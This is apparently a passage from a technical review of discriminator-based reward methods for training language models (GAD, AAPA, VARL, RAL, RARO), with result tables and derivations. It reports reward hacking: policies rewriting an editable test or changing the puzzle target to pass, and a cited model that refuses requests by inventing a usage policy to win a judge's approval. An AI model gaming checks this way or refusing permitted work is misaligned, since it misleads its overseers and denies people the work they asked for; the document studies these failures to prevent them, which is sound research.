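Full answers no longer get a huge reward, so the violent swing is gone too. But the store still holds many full answers, so they now score lowest even though the policy writes far too few of them. This delays the correction, though the delay should be short with a store that covers only 16 steps. Ma and colleagues prove that stored answers make the reward more accurate if they reduce its noise by more than the error they introduce, but they assume this condition holds and don't measure it.

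The method improved the students. The table gives averages over four test sets, scored as before but with different judges.

| Student | Judge | Before training | SFT | GAD | GAD with stored answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
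| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The gain over plain GAD is consistently 1.0 to 2.0 points. Plain GAD does worse here than in the original paper, and with the Qwen student and the Qwen3.5 judge, it scores about the same as SFT.

It's less clear that forgetting was the problem. In one run of 748 updates, the plain discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below 50% six times, compared with once for a discriminator that also trained on stored answers, but such dips could have many causes. Scoring the student's early answers with discriminators from late in training would be a more direct test.

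The discriminator's average accuracy was 89% without stored answers and 90% with them, where chance is 50%. It could still usually distinguish each student's answers from its teacher's, so the students' answers must have improved without becoming indistinguishable from the teacher's.

### Telling the models apart without ranking the answers

A discriminator that tells the student's answers from the teacher's with 90% accuracy can still be a poor reward. GRPO compares the student's eight answers only with one another, and the discriminator's training doesn't directly require it to rank them.

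*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss can even discourage the discriminator from ranking the student's answers against each other. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2. If two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If the better one scores 1 and the worse one −1, their average score is still 0, but the average loss rises to 0.181. In general, for a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

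This seems to conflict with the formula for a perfect discriminator, which gives a joke +1.61 and a full answer −1.95. They differ because the proof holds the teacher's score fixed. When the teacher and the student sometimes write the same kind of answer, scoring that kind highly also raises the teacher's scores, which lowers the loss. The incentive to rank disappears when all the student's answers share a giveaway that the teacher's lack, because the discriminator can then decide every comparison by the giveaway alone.

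*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for why GAD gained less in its experiments than other methods that train on the student's answers. When the student starts far from the teacher, as in mathematics without a reasoning mode, the discriminator may separate them so easily that its scores give little information about which of the student's answers is better.

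GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If eight scores differ only by noise of about 0.01, the division scales that noise up into advantages of about the usual size, and the student learns from it as if it were a real preference.

Cui and colleagues counted the groups whose spread was less than 15% of the spread across all rewards at that step. With GAD, this was about 8.5% of groups throughout a run of 1,500 steps. Their own method brought it below 2%, and in all the remaining cases the eight answers were identical. It makes two changes:

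- An extra term in the discriminator's loss pulls the eight sorted scores towards evenly spaced points of a bell curve around their average.
- Before GRPO computes the advantages, the method standardises the scores and raises their size to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. A score of 2 becomes 2.83 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.35, so clear differences count for more.

With Qwen2.5-72B as judge, these changes raised the 3B student's score from 48.4 to 50.2, compared with the teacher's 51.2. After one pass of adversarial training, the bell-curve term alone lowered the score to 47.5, while the power alone gave 48.9. The bell curve forces apart even the scores of equally good answers, so it can't by itself make the ranking correct. That may be why it needs either the power or a longer run. After two passes, the bell curve alone gave 49.6.

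The extra length nearly disappeared as well. A 1.5B student averaged 396 tokens with GAD and 336 with the new method, close to the teacher's 329. (The paper reports 438 and 328 for the 3B student, but its GAD figure is identical to the one Ye and colleagues published, so it probably comes from their longer run.) Some of GAD's padding therefore seems to come from how the reward reaches the student, which retraining the discriminator alone doesn't fix.

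Tests with checkable answers show more clearly whether imitation made the student more capable. On 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5B student scored 46.4% before training, 39.8% after SFT, 44.0% after GAD and 49.6% with the new method. So GAD made the student better at chat, as scored by the judge, but slightly worse at mathematics, which made up only 3.4% of the training prompts.

### A frozen discriminator as an anchor

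A frozen discriminator can still be useful in a smaller role. In *AAPA*, Qian, An and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow instructions such as "include these four keywords". The main reward is a verifiable reward, in which a program gives 1 if the answer meets the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The discriminator adds a weak pull towards an expert answer that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote in advance for the same prompt.

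The discriminator is POLAR, an existing reward model that estimates whether two answers are likely to come from the same model. Qian and colleagues squeeze its score into a number p between 0 and 1, then compute

anchor = 1 − 8(p − 0.5)².

This peaks at 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to −1 when p is 0 or 1. At p = 0.9, it is −0.28. A policy that keeps driving POLAR's score higher is therefore penalised, whereas GAD's reward has no upper limit. The formula makes sense if 0.5 means that the discriminator can't tell the two answers apart. But Qian and colleagues describe p as a measure of similarity, which would mean the anchor penalises an answer for being too similar to the expert's.

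Adding the anchor to GRPO raised a 0.6B model's average score on two instruction-following tests from 74.1 to 79.6, and a 4B model's from 86.9 to 88.2.

The low weight is essential. Qian and colleagues recommend between 0.0001 and 0.01. In one experiment, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 63% to 27%, and on one programming test from 33% to 4%. How the score enters training also matters. Adding POLAR's raw score to the verifiable reward gave 68.5 on instruction following, compared with 78.9 when the anchor was a separate term in the loss. GRPO's learning rate was also a tenth of GAD's, so the policy had less opportunity to find the discriminator's weaknesses.

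The discriminator's contribution is uncertain. Qian and colleagues also tried two anchors based only on answer length. On one instruction-following test, the 4B model scored 87.1 with GRPO alone, 88.5 with POLAR, and 88.2 and 89.7 with the length-based anchors. For that model, most of the benefit may come from keeping answers about as long as the expert's. The problem with GAD's frozen discriminator was runaway answer length, so a simple length rule might have prevented some of that failure too.

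The verifiable reward is probably the main reason a frozen discriminator is safe here, because resembling the expert doesn't help an answer pass the check. When Qian and colleagues replaced the check with a learned reward model, the reward kept rising while the 0.6B model's instruction-following score fell from 56.6 before training to 16.7 two thirds of the way through the data. With the anchor, the score was 19.6.

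## VARL: human resemblance rewarded only when the answer passes a test

AAPA combines an automatic check with a weak pull towards an expert's answer. A stricter design lets the check decide whether resemblance counts at all. Damani and colleagues presented such a method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. The reward is

reward = V × D,

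where V is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is a co-trained discriminator's probability that the answer is one of the demonstrations (example answers, usually written by people). In the earlier example of jokes and full answers, a check on whether the reply answers the question would give every joke zero, however human it looked. The discriminator would only influence how the policy writes its full answers.

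### Multiplying instead of adding

The obvious alternative is to add V and D, which is how Echo-N1 combines its two rewards. The difference matters most when the check has a loophole. Suppose a policy can either solve 20% of some puzzles honestly or pass the check every time by cheating. The discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5 and cheating 0.02.

| | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt that passes | 1.50 | 0.50 |
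| Honest attempt that fails | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average honest attempt | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Cheating | 1.02 | 0.02 |

With the sum, cheating gets more reward than honest attempts until the policy can solve more than 52% of the puzzles, and a policy that has switched to cheating is unlikely to reach that level. With the product, honest attempts get five times as much reward as cheating from the start.

Damani and colleagues tried both. The choice made little difference for bug fixing, but the product did much better on a number puzzle with a loophole like this one. The product also has no weight to tune, because scaling either factor only rescales the whole reward.

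Multiplying the test result by the discriminator score D gives a failing answer no reward, but it also gives almost none to a correct answer that looks nothing like the demonstrations. The VARL paper's claim that multiplying makes correctness the primary objective is therefore only partly true. A policy that passes 90% of the time with an average D of 0.2 gets 0.18, while one that passes 50% of the time with an average D of 0.5 gets 0.25. Adding the two terms would instead favour the more accurate policy, by 1.1 to 1.0. The product is a good choice if odd-looking answers that pass are mostly cheats, and a worse one if they are mostly unusual but valid solutions.

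### Why the reward is the plain probability

The average reward under VARL is the pass rate times the average D of the passing answers. Since D has no effect on the reward for failing answers, Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator only on answers that passed. This also keeps it from learning to separate demonstrations from obvious failures, which would be easy but useless.

For a perfect discriminator, the average D has an exact formula. Let h be an answer's frequency among the demonstrations and p its frequency among the policy's passing answers, so that D = h/(h + p). The average is then the sum of hp/(h + p) over all answers, which equals

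1/2 − Δ/4, where Δ is the sum of (h − p)²/(h + p).

Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) also calls triangular discrimination. It is 0 when the two mixes agree and 2 when they have no answer in common, so raising the average D from 0 towards its maximum of 0.5 lowers Δ. *On f-divergences between Cauchy distributions* (2021) notes that Δ is symmetric, unlike the KL divergence, and that its square root is a true distance.

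Damani and colleagues compared D with three other rewards derived from the same discriminator. The table shows all four for the starting policy in the example of jokes and full answers, ignoring the check.

| Reward | Average at the start | Average once the mixes agree | For a text 1,000 times as common among people | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −1.06 | 0 | 6.9 | Reverse KL |
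| −log(1 − D) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 6.9 | One side of Jensen–Shannon |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | 0.77 | 1 | 31.6 | Squared Hellinger |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.999 | Vincze–Le Cam |

The log-odds work well as a reward on their own but badly when multiplied by the test result. A passing answer would get −1.06 on average and a failing one 0, so the policy would get more reward by failing. The second and third rewards are never negative, but they have no upper limit, so a single rare text can dominate an update. D is never negative and has an upper limit.

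Training departs slightly from the divergence. An update treats D as fixed, so it uses a slope of D, while the exact slope of hp/(h + p) as p changes is D². This probably matters little, because D and D² rank the answers in the same order and each is the same for every answer when p equals h.

### Keeping the two models in balance

VARL trains its policy with GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation, a step that can amplify noise in GAD. The discriminator is a copy of the policy's starting model with a classifier on top. It trains alone for 20 steps. After that, Damani and colleagues update it only when its accuracy on the newest answers falls below 80%, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the policy.

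Half of its machine-written examples are recent, and half are drawn at random from all passing answers so far, a much longer history than the 16 steps in Ma and colleagues' store. Even with these measures, the paper lists instability among the method's main remaining problems.

### Bug fixes that leave most of the program alone

The bugs came from RunBugRun, a collection of programs that people submitted to coding competitions, with tests and a human fix for each. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 of these programs and tested it on 500 from different problems. They prompted the model to correct the code, not rewrite it from scratch. The model reasoned before it answered, but the discriminator received only the problem, the buggy program and the finished fix, because the human fixes came without reasoning.

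VARL raised accuracy, the share of fixes that passed every test, from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone gave about the same accuracy, but the resulting policy rewrote whole programs, contrary to the instruction. VARL's edits were close in size to the human ones, measured in tokens inserted or deleted.

One buggy program stores the output of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it uses ^ for powers, although ^ means something else in Python. The SFT model corrected only the powers, so the program still failed. The policy trained on the tests alone replaced the program with a different one, which was also wrong. VARL's policy fixed both faults and kept the rest of the program.

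Here, more human-like edits are mostly also more useful, since a programmer has to review the change and a small one is easier to review. But edit size is the only aspect of style the experiment measures. A plain penalty on the number of changed tokens might have worked as well, just as simple length rules matched or beat POLAR for one of AAPA's models.

### Stories and the ominous tone

For fiction, Damani and colleagues used 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit with popular human responses, and started from an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No program can check a story, so they used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and V was 1 if it picked the policy's story over the human one. For the final test on 200 other prompts, they used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with different instructions.

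VARL's win rate against the human stories rose from 2% to 22%, where 50% would be parity. Training on the judge alone did marginally better but produced a much narrower set of stories. GPT-5.5 sorted stories by 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and found an ominous tone in more than half of the judge-only stories, compared with 10% of the human ones. It classed 30% of the judge-only stories as overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix.

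In one prompt, elves and dwarves received a portal to this world but humans built their own. The story from the policy trained on the judge alone describes the sky turning yellow and then black as humanity pours through, and it ends with a series of pronouncements, including "Let us walk into the fire." VARL's story is about a farmer who repairs his missing brother's pack and uses it to find him. It's easier to read, but the farmer wonders where the pack went and then suddenly has it, with no explanation.

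An LLM judge is a rather weak check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model against a judge that reasons before scoring. The trained model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. On creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, rated these outputs above Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

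A discriminator trained on human stories should easily recognise such a refusal as machine-made, which is a good argument for VARL. But the same result shows that two judges can share a weakness, so using a different judge for the final test doesn't guarantee that the 22% figure is reliable. No human readers rated VARL's stories.

### Length as a shortcut

In the story experiment, the discriminator compared short descriptions of the stories instead of the stories themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the descriptions, with at most three sentences each on plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Damani and colleagues call this choice of input a feature space. For the bug fixes and the puzzle, they only removed the policy's reasoning from the discriminator's input.

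When the discriminator was given the raw stories instead of descriptions, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung widely between long and short. Training was less stable than with descriptions, and the judge chose the policy's stories less often.

The policy probably kept overshooting the length of human answers, and each retrained discriminator then reversed the reward, as in the earlier example of jokes and full answers. But in GAD, retraining kept length from growing unchecked.

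Descriptions remove the shortcut by leaving out information, so the policy gets no signal about anything omitted, such as stock phrases or favourite names. A detector that reads the full text might therefore still recognise its stories easily. The descriptions also cover tone, richness of detail and originality, which are among the 15 features in the evaluation, so VARL's closer match to human stories is partly on qualities that were described to the discriminator.

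### A puzzle with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which cheating is easy to do and measure. The model must combine some numbers to reach a target, for example 2, 29 and 54 to reach 56 (54/2 + 29). It receives a solution file to complete and a test file that checks the solution, and it returns both. It can pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test so that every answer passes.

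Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 of these puzzles and tested it on 800. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so the discriminator compared one model's answers with another's. o4-mini had cheated in 10% of the demonstrations. During training, V was computed with the test file that the policy returned, while the evaluation used the original test.

True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with VARL, nearly as high as for a policy trained on the original test. A policy trained on the editable test alone stopped attempting the arithmetic and edited the test instead. VARL's policy also started to tamper around step 30, but the rate soon fell back to almost zero. The researchers hypothesize that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the policy.

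The formula for a perfect discriminator partly supports this. If the policy tampers in half of its passing answers and o4-mini in a tenth, a tampered answer scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. But once the policy's rate falls to 10%, both score 0.5 and the discriminator no longer favors honest answers. VARL ended at about 1%, well below the rate in its demonstrations. The long memory may explain this, since old tampered answers keep tampering associated with the policy. Alternatively, the discriminator may have distinguished the policy's way of tampering from o4-mini's.

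The evaluation may also have missed some cheating. Khalifa and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model without demonstrations, and it cheated in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target number in the solution file and never by editing the test. Damani and colleagues say their evaluation runs the policy's solution file against the original test, which would accept a changed target unless the script also restores the original numbers. The evaluation probably missed little, though, because a larger model that first trained on o4-mini's demonstrations cheated almost entirely by editing the test.

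Damani and colleagues say that VARL can discourage reward hacking when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour, as nine tenths of these did, but they don't claim that it will always prevent hacking. If most of the demonstrations contained tampering, the discriminator would presumably encourage it.

This loophole also has simpler remedies. About 1.2% of the demonstrations that Khalifa and colleagues collected from o4-mini contained tampering, and after supervised fine-tuning on them, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat in over 96% of its answers during reinforcement learning. When they removed the tampered demonstrations before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%. Penalising tampered answers also worked, and a developer can detect these just by comparing the returned files with the originals. A discriminator is more attractive when nobody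 knows in advance what the cheating will look like.

### KL penalties against the discriminator

The conventional way to keep a policy close to its demonstrations is SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues tested this on the puzzle with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the tampering rate stayed above 96% at all three. VARL, with a weight of 0.001, cut it to 1%. On stories, a heavier penalty kept the policy closer to human writing but lowered the win rate, and even with the heaviest penalty the stories were less humanlike than VARL's.

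Setting the penalty's weight to zero is a fair baseline, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that recent work with verifiable rewards has generally dropped the penalty.

Damani and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty working token by token, whereas tampering is a property of the whole answer. A tampered answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one and so receive only a small penalty. This explanation isn't quite right, because the token-level terms add up to the divergence between whole answers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, likewise treat token-level and whole-answer penalties as equivalent for chatbots.

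The size of the penalty explains the result better. Suppose the SFT model tampers in 2% of its answers. A policy that tampers every time, but otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.02), or 3.9, from that model. At a weight of 0.01, this lowers the average reward by 0.04, while passing every test instead of 20% of them raises it by 0.8.

The penalty also doesn't control the direction in which the policy changes, only how much it changes, a point *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes formally. A discriminator does control the direction, by pushing the policy towards the demonstrations.

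The experiment shows that small KL weights don't prevent tampering, but a much larger one might have done better. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a wide range of weights when they trained a chatbot on a weak reward model and scored it with a stronger one. The chatbot's score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty but rose to 16.8 with the best KL weight. It reached 16.9 with a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster as an answer becomes less likely under the starting model.

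In their other experiments, on tasks such as traffic control, Laidlaw and colleagues used a co-trained discriminator to estimate how far a policy had drifted from its starting behaviour, and penalised the drift. They therefore used discriminators against reward hacking before VARL did. Keeping a policy near its starting behaviour is less useful when the starting policy solves only a fifth of the puzzles.

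### What the discriminator taught without the check

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on D alone, keeping the tasks and demonstrations the same and removing only the check on the answer. This gives direct evidence of what a policy learns from a discriminator.

| Task | Resemblance to the demonstrations | Correctness or quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixing | Small edits | Accuracy did not improve |
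| Stories | Close to the human mix of features | Win rate rose slightly |
| Number puzzle | Little tampering | Accuracy barely improved |

In these runs the discriminator also trained on failing answers, so learning to spot wrong answers would have helped it, but apparently it didn't learn to. A fix that changes one line looks human whether or not the new line is right. The discriminator would have to work out what the program does to tell the difference, and it has to produce its score without reasoning first. Damani and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the flat accuracy, arguing that the discriminator would have served as a verifier if correctness had been easy to learn from the demonstrations.

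SFT on the same demonstrations produced small edits and little tampering, but it also improved accuracy only slightly. On stories it lowered the win rate because the policy's writing became incoherent and repetitive. Training with D alone as the reward avoided that decline, probably because the policy learned from text it had generated itself.

These policies were small and made only one pass over the data, so the result doesn't rule out that a discriminator can teach correctness. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* reports that training with only a discriminator did teach it.

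## RAL: reference answers as the only source of reward

Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), introduced by researchers at the company Edison Scientific in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, doesn't use the automatic check that VARL relies on. The policy's only reward comes from a discriminator trained alongside it, which estimates the probability that the policy's answer is one of the references. With a large enough discriminator, RAL matched or beat training with an exact check on arithmetic, a number puzzle and a chemistry task. It also trained a model to write grant abstracts that biomedical researchers couldn't reliably tell from real ones, although the abstracts cite experiments nobody carried out.

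### How RAL trains the judge

The discriminator is a language model, which the paper calls a judge. It receives a question and an answer, and outputs one token, A if the answer is a reference answer or B if the policy wrote it. The probability of A is the reward. The judge never receives the policy's reasoning, and the references contain none, so the policy has to find useful reasoning by trial and error, as it would with an automatic check. An answer in the wrong format gets zero reward. The policy trains with GRPO and a KL penalty.

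The judge is a separate model and can be much larger than the policy. The researchers used several measures to keep the two in balance:

- An update gate, similar to VARL's, skips the judge's training while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped steps in a row, the judge trains anyway, so that it doesn't fall too far behind the policy.
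- Replay mixes old outputs into the judge's training, as in VARL. A third of each batch comes from the policy's last 500 steps.
- An averaged copy of the judge computes the rewards. With each update, this copy moves only 0.5% of the way towards the judge in training, so a sudden change in the judge takes about 140 updates to have half its effect on the reward.

They used replay and averaging only for the grant abstracts.

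### From surface cues to deeper ones

The paper's hypothesis is that, with capable models, this kind of training moves from surface cues to deeper ones. The judge may first separate the two sources by length or formatting, which the policy then learns to copy. Once the policy has matched a surface cue, the cue no longer helps the judge, which then has to find a deeper one. Otherwise, one would expect training to stay superficial, with neither the judge nor the policy getting closer to what makes an answer good.

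Suppose the reference answers to a number puzzle always put spaces around the arithmetic signs, and the policy's answers do so 10% of the time. A judge that has learned only this cue scores a spaced answer 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and any other answer 0. The policy soon learns to add the spaces. Spacing then no longer separates the two sources, so a judge that relies on it can do no better than score every answer 0.5. It can improve only by checking whether the arithmetic is right.

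A judge that can't do the arithmetic would stay at 0.5, and the policy would learn nothing more. Something like this may explain why accuracy hardly improved when Damani and colleagues removed the check from VARL.

### Results on tasks with a hidden check

The researchers tested RAL on three tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, but they kept the checks out of training and used them only to measure the results. In the first task, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. The second is Countdown-Code, a number puzzle that VARL also used. In the third, the policy works out a molecule's formula from its structure, which is written as a line of text. All the models come from the Qwen3 family.

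| | Multiplication | Number puzzle | Chemical formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the policy | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
| Exact check as the reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Check multiplied by a judge of the policy's size | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge of the policy's size | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |
| SFT on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |

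The figures for multiplication and chemistry are accuracies, but those for the puzzle are average rewards. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, so 0.878 means the policy solved about 85% of the puzzles.

On multiplication and the puzzle, RAL's lead over the exact check is within the margin of error, so the two methods are roughly tied. This is still a strong result for a method that never uses the check. But RAL had the advantage of longer training than the other methods, because it has to learn its reward first. The researchers also reported each method's best test score from any point in training, which gives a longer run more chances of a lucky score.

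RAL's lead on chemical formulas is much larger. The paper suggests that a pass-or-fail reward gives no training signal when all eight answers in a group are wrong, while the judge can still score a near miss above a wild guess. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the pass-or-fail check by a judge's score also gives every wrong answer zero, and that version still scored almost ten points higher than the check alone. Something else must explain that gap, perhaps ordinary variation between training runs, and it could explain part of RAL's lead too.

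SFT beat every other method on this task by a wide margin. Where a model can learn the answers directly from the references, adversarial training apparently takes more time and compute and teaches the model less. On multiplication, SFT failed almost completely. The references contain only the final product, so SFT trained the model to write the product of two four-digit numbers without any working, whereas RAL's policy could reason first.

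### Why these tasks suit the method

Each multiplication problem has one right answer, and every reference gives it. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the formula h/(h + p) gives a right answer a reward of 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83, and a wrong answer a reward of 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so these rewards lead to the same update as rewards of 1 and 0. A perfect discriminator therefore trains the policy the same way as the exact check. In the example of jokes and full answers, by contrast, a perfect discriminator trained the policy to be unhelpful, because most of the people it learned from were unhelpful.

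The answers are also short and leave little room for style. A product is just a string of digits. For the puzzle, the judge receives only the arithmetic expression and a note on whether the policy changed the test file.

The actual judges were imperfect because they had to give a verdict without reasoning first. But rough arithmetic checks can be quite informative. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The judges tended to give lower scores to answers further from the right one, and this link was stronger for larger judges.

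The claim that RAL learns from reference answers alone needs some qualification. The puzzle judge's prompt lists the rules for a valid solution, and the multiplication judge's prompt describes the references as exact products. GPT-5.5 wrote the puzzle references, and the researchers kept only those that passed an automatic check. The chemistry judge's prompt doesn't describe a correct answer beyond repeating the question, so the chemistry task is the best test of the claim.

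These details may help explain why RAL taught correctness on the puzzle when Damani and colleagues' discriminator barely did. Their discriminator was no larger than the policy, and a tenth of their demonstrations contained cheating. Training length probably matters too. RAL took 4,000 steps, or about 17 passes through the puzzles, to overtake the exact check, while Damani and colleagues' policies made only one pass. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

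These tasks are also a weak test of the hypothesis about deeper cues, because such short answers give the judge few surface cues to begin with.

### How much the judge's size matters

On multiplication and the puzzle, RAL did worse than the exact check when the judge was the same size as the policy. With the smaller judges on the puzzle, the policy stopped improving or got worse. RAL came close to the exact check with the 14B judge and did better than it with the 32B judge, which was about 19 times the size of the policy. A developer can discard the judge after training, so a larger judge adds only to the cost of training.

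*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar benefit in creative writing with frozen judges. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and the policy trained on that preference with DPO. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, those larger than the 4B policy still improved its stories further. The stories were scored by a 32B model trained on Reddit votes, not by human readers.

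In RAL's experiments, a more accurate judge wasn't always a better reward. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories, but judges that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Echo-N1's context-free judge also did well in tests and badly as a reward.

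In *EvoLM* (2026), larger judges were more accurate but did not produce better policies. The judges are frozen and score answers against a list of criteria, written by a model that keeps learning. The policy trained with a 1.7B judge averaged 69.3% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 66.5% to 69.0% for policies trained with larger judges. The paper suggests that larger judges can work with vague criteria, which puts less pressure on the model writing the criteria to make them precise. Size probably helps more in RAL because the judge has no detailed written criteria and has to infer from examples what a good answer looks like.

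### RARO, where one model plays both roles

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) had already trained reasoning models on expert answers without a verifier. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses a single model as both the policy and the discriminator, which they call a critic. The critic receives an expert answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

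On the number puzzle and mathematics problems, the critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so a tie is its best choice unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie. The tie option keeps the reward steady once the two answers are about equally good, when a forced choice would be nearly random. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time.

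The table shows accuracy in percent. The puzzle is a version of Countdown in which four numbers have to make 24.

| Task and model size | Best other method without a check | RARO | Exact check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number puzzle, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO clearly beat the other methods that used no check, but scored below the model trained on the exact check in all but one setting. When the models wrote several answers to each puzzle and picked one by comparing them in a knockout tournament, RARO scored 75.0% and the model trained on the exact check scored 71.0%, presumably because RARO's model had also practised comparing answers.

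The gap is largest on the mathematics problems, even though their answers are also short and their references are also correct. Checking one of these answers often requires solving the problem, and the critic is no better at that than the policy because they are the same model. A larger critic might close the gap, as a larger judge did for RAL, but the RAL experiments don't include mathematics this hard.

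Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on the 1.5B mathematics run. Without stored answers from earlier in training, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, as the policy cycled through a few tricks that the critic kept forgetting. When the critic had to answer without reasoning, it rated everything a tie and accuracy fell to 35.9%. This seems to conflict with Raychev and colleagues, possibly because a judge can often assess a story from a quick impression but can rarely check a difficult calculation that way.

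RARO also worked on poetry. After training on about 40,000 published poems, the 7B model's poems beat the human originals in 25.0% of GPT-5's comparisons, up from 5.9% with SFT. Training was less stable than on mathematics, and rewards swung up and down.

### Oysters under a frozen judge

The RAL researchers also compared their method with a frozen judge, using 5,000 biomedical research abstracts as references. The policy, an 8B model, always received the same instruction to write a plausible research abstract. The instruction gave no title and did not mention biomedicine.

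The frozen judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 with a prompt. Unlike RAL's judge, it was given the name of the field and a real abstract to compare with each generated one. The policy received a reward of 1 when Haiku picked the generated abstract as the real one, and 0 otherwise.

The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in environmental toxicology, while the references were biomedical research. The paper prints two of the abstracts, both of which earned the full reward. In both, adult oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 mm spend 28 days in contaminated water.

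This is the same kind of collapse as the one onto jokes in the earlier example, because Haiku judged each abstract separately and couldn't penalise the repetition. With RAL's judge, a 14B model that kept training, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity dipped but then returned to about its starting level.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because Haiku was also a different model, had no training for the task and gave a yes-or-no reward. GAD's comparison of a frozen and a retrained discriminator was cleaner, and so is the one in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026). That paper's discriminator is a simple statistical model that scores an answer from eight numbers: ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, its mix of topics, and its length. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, so they were machine-written,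 like the policy's answers. The table shows how often, excluding ties, an LLM judge preferred the trained 3B policy to the original model when training started from an SFT version.

| Features | Frozen discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With the frozen discriminator, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Retraining the discriminator kept the average answer near 648 tokens. The frozen discriminator had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations, and the policy exploited this until its answers usually scored higher than the real demonstrations.

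This result supports the first half of RAL's hypothesis, that retraining stops a surface cue from increasing the reward. However, retraining made little difference once Wiliński and colleagues had removed the cue by hand. Removing a cue by hand is possible with eight named features, but not with a judge that reads the whole text, because nobody knows in advance which cue the policy will find. The experiment provides no evidence for the second half of the hypothesis, since a discriminator limited to eight numbers has no deeper cues to find.

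### Grant abstracts and invented findings

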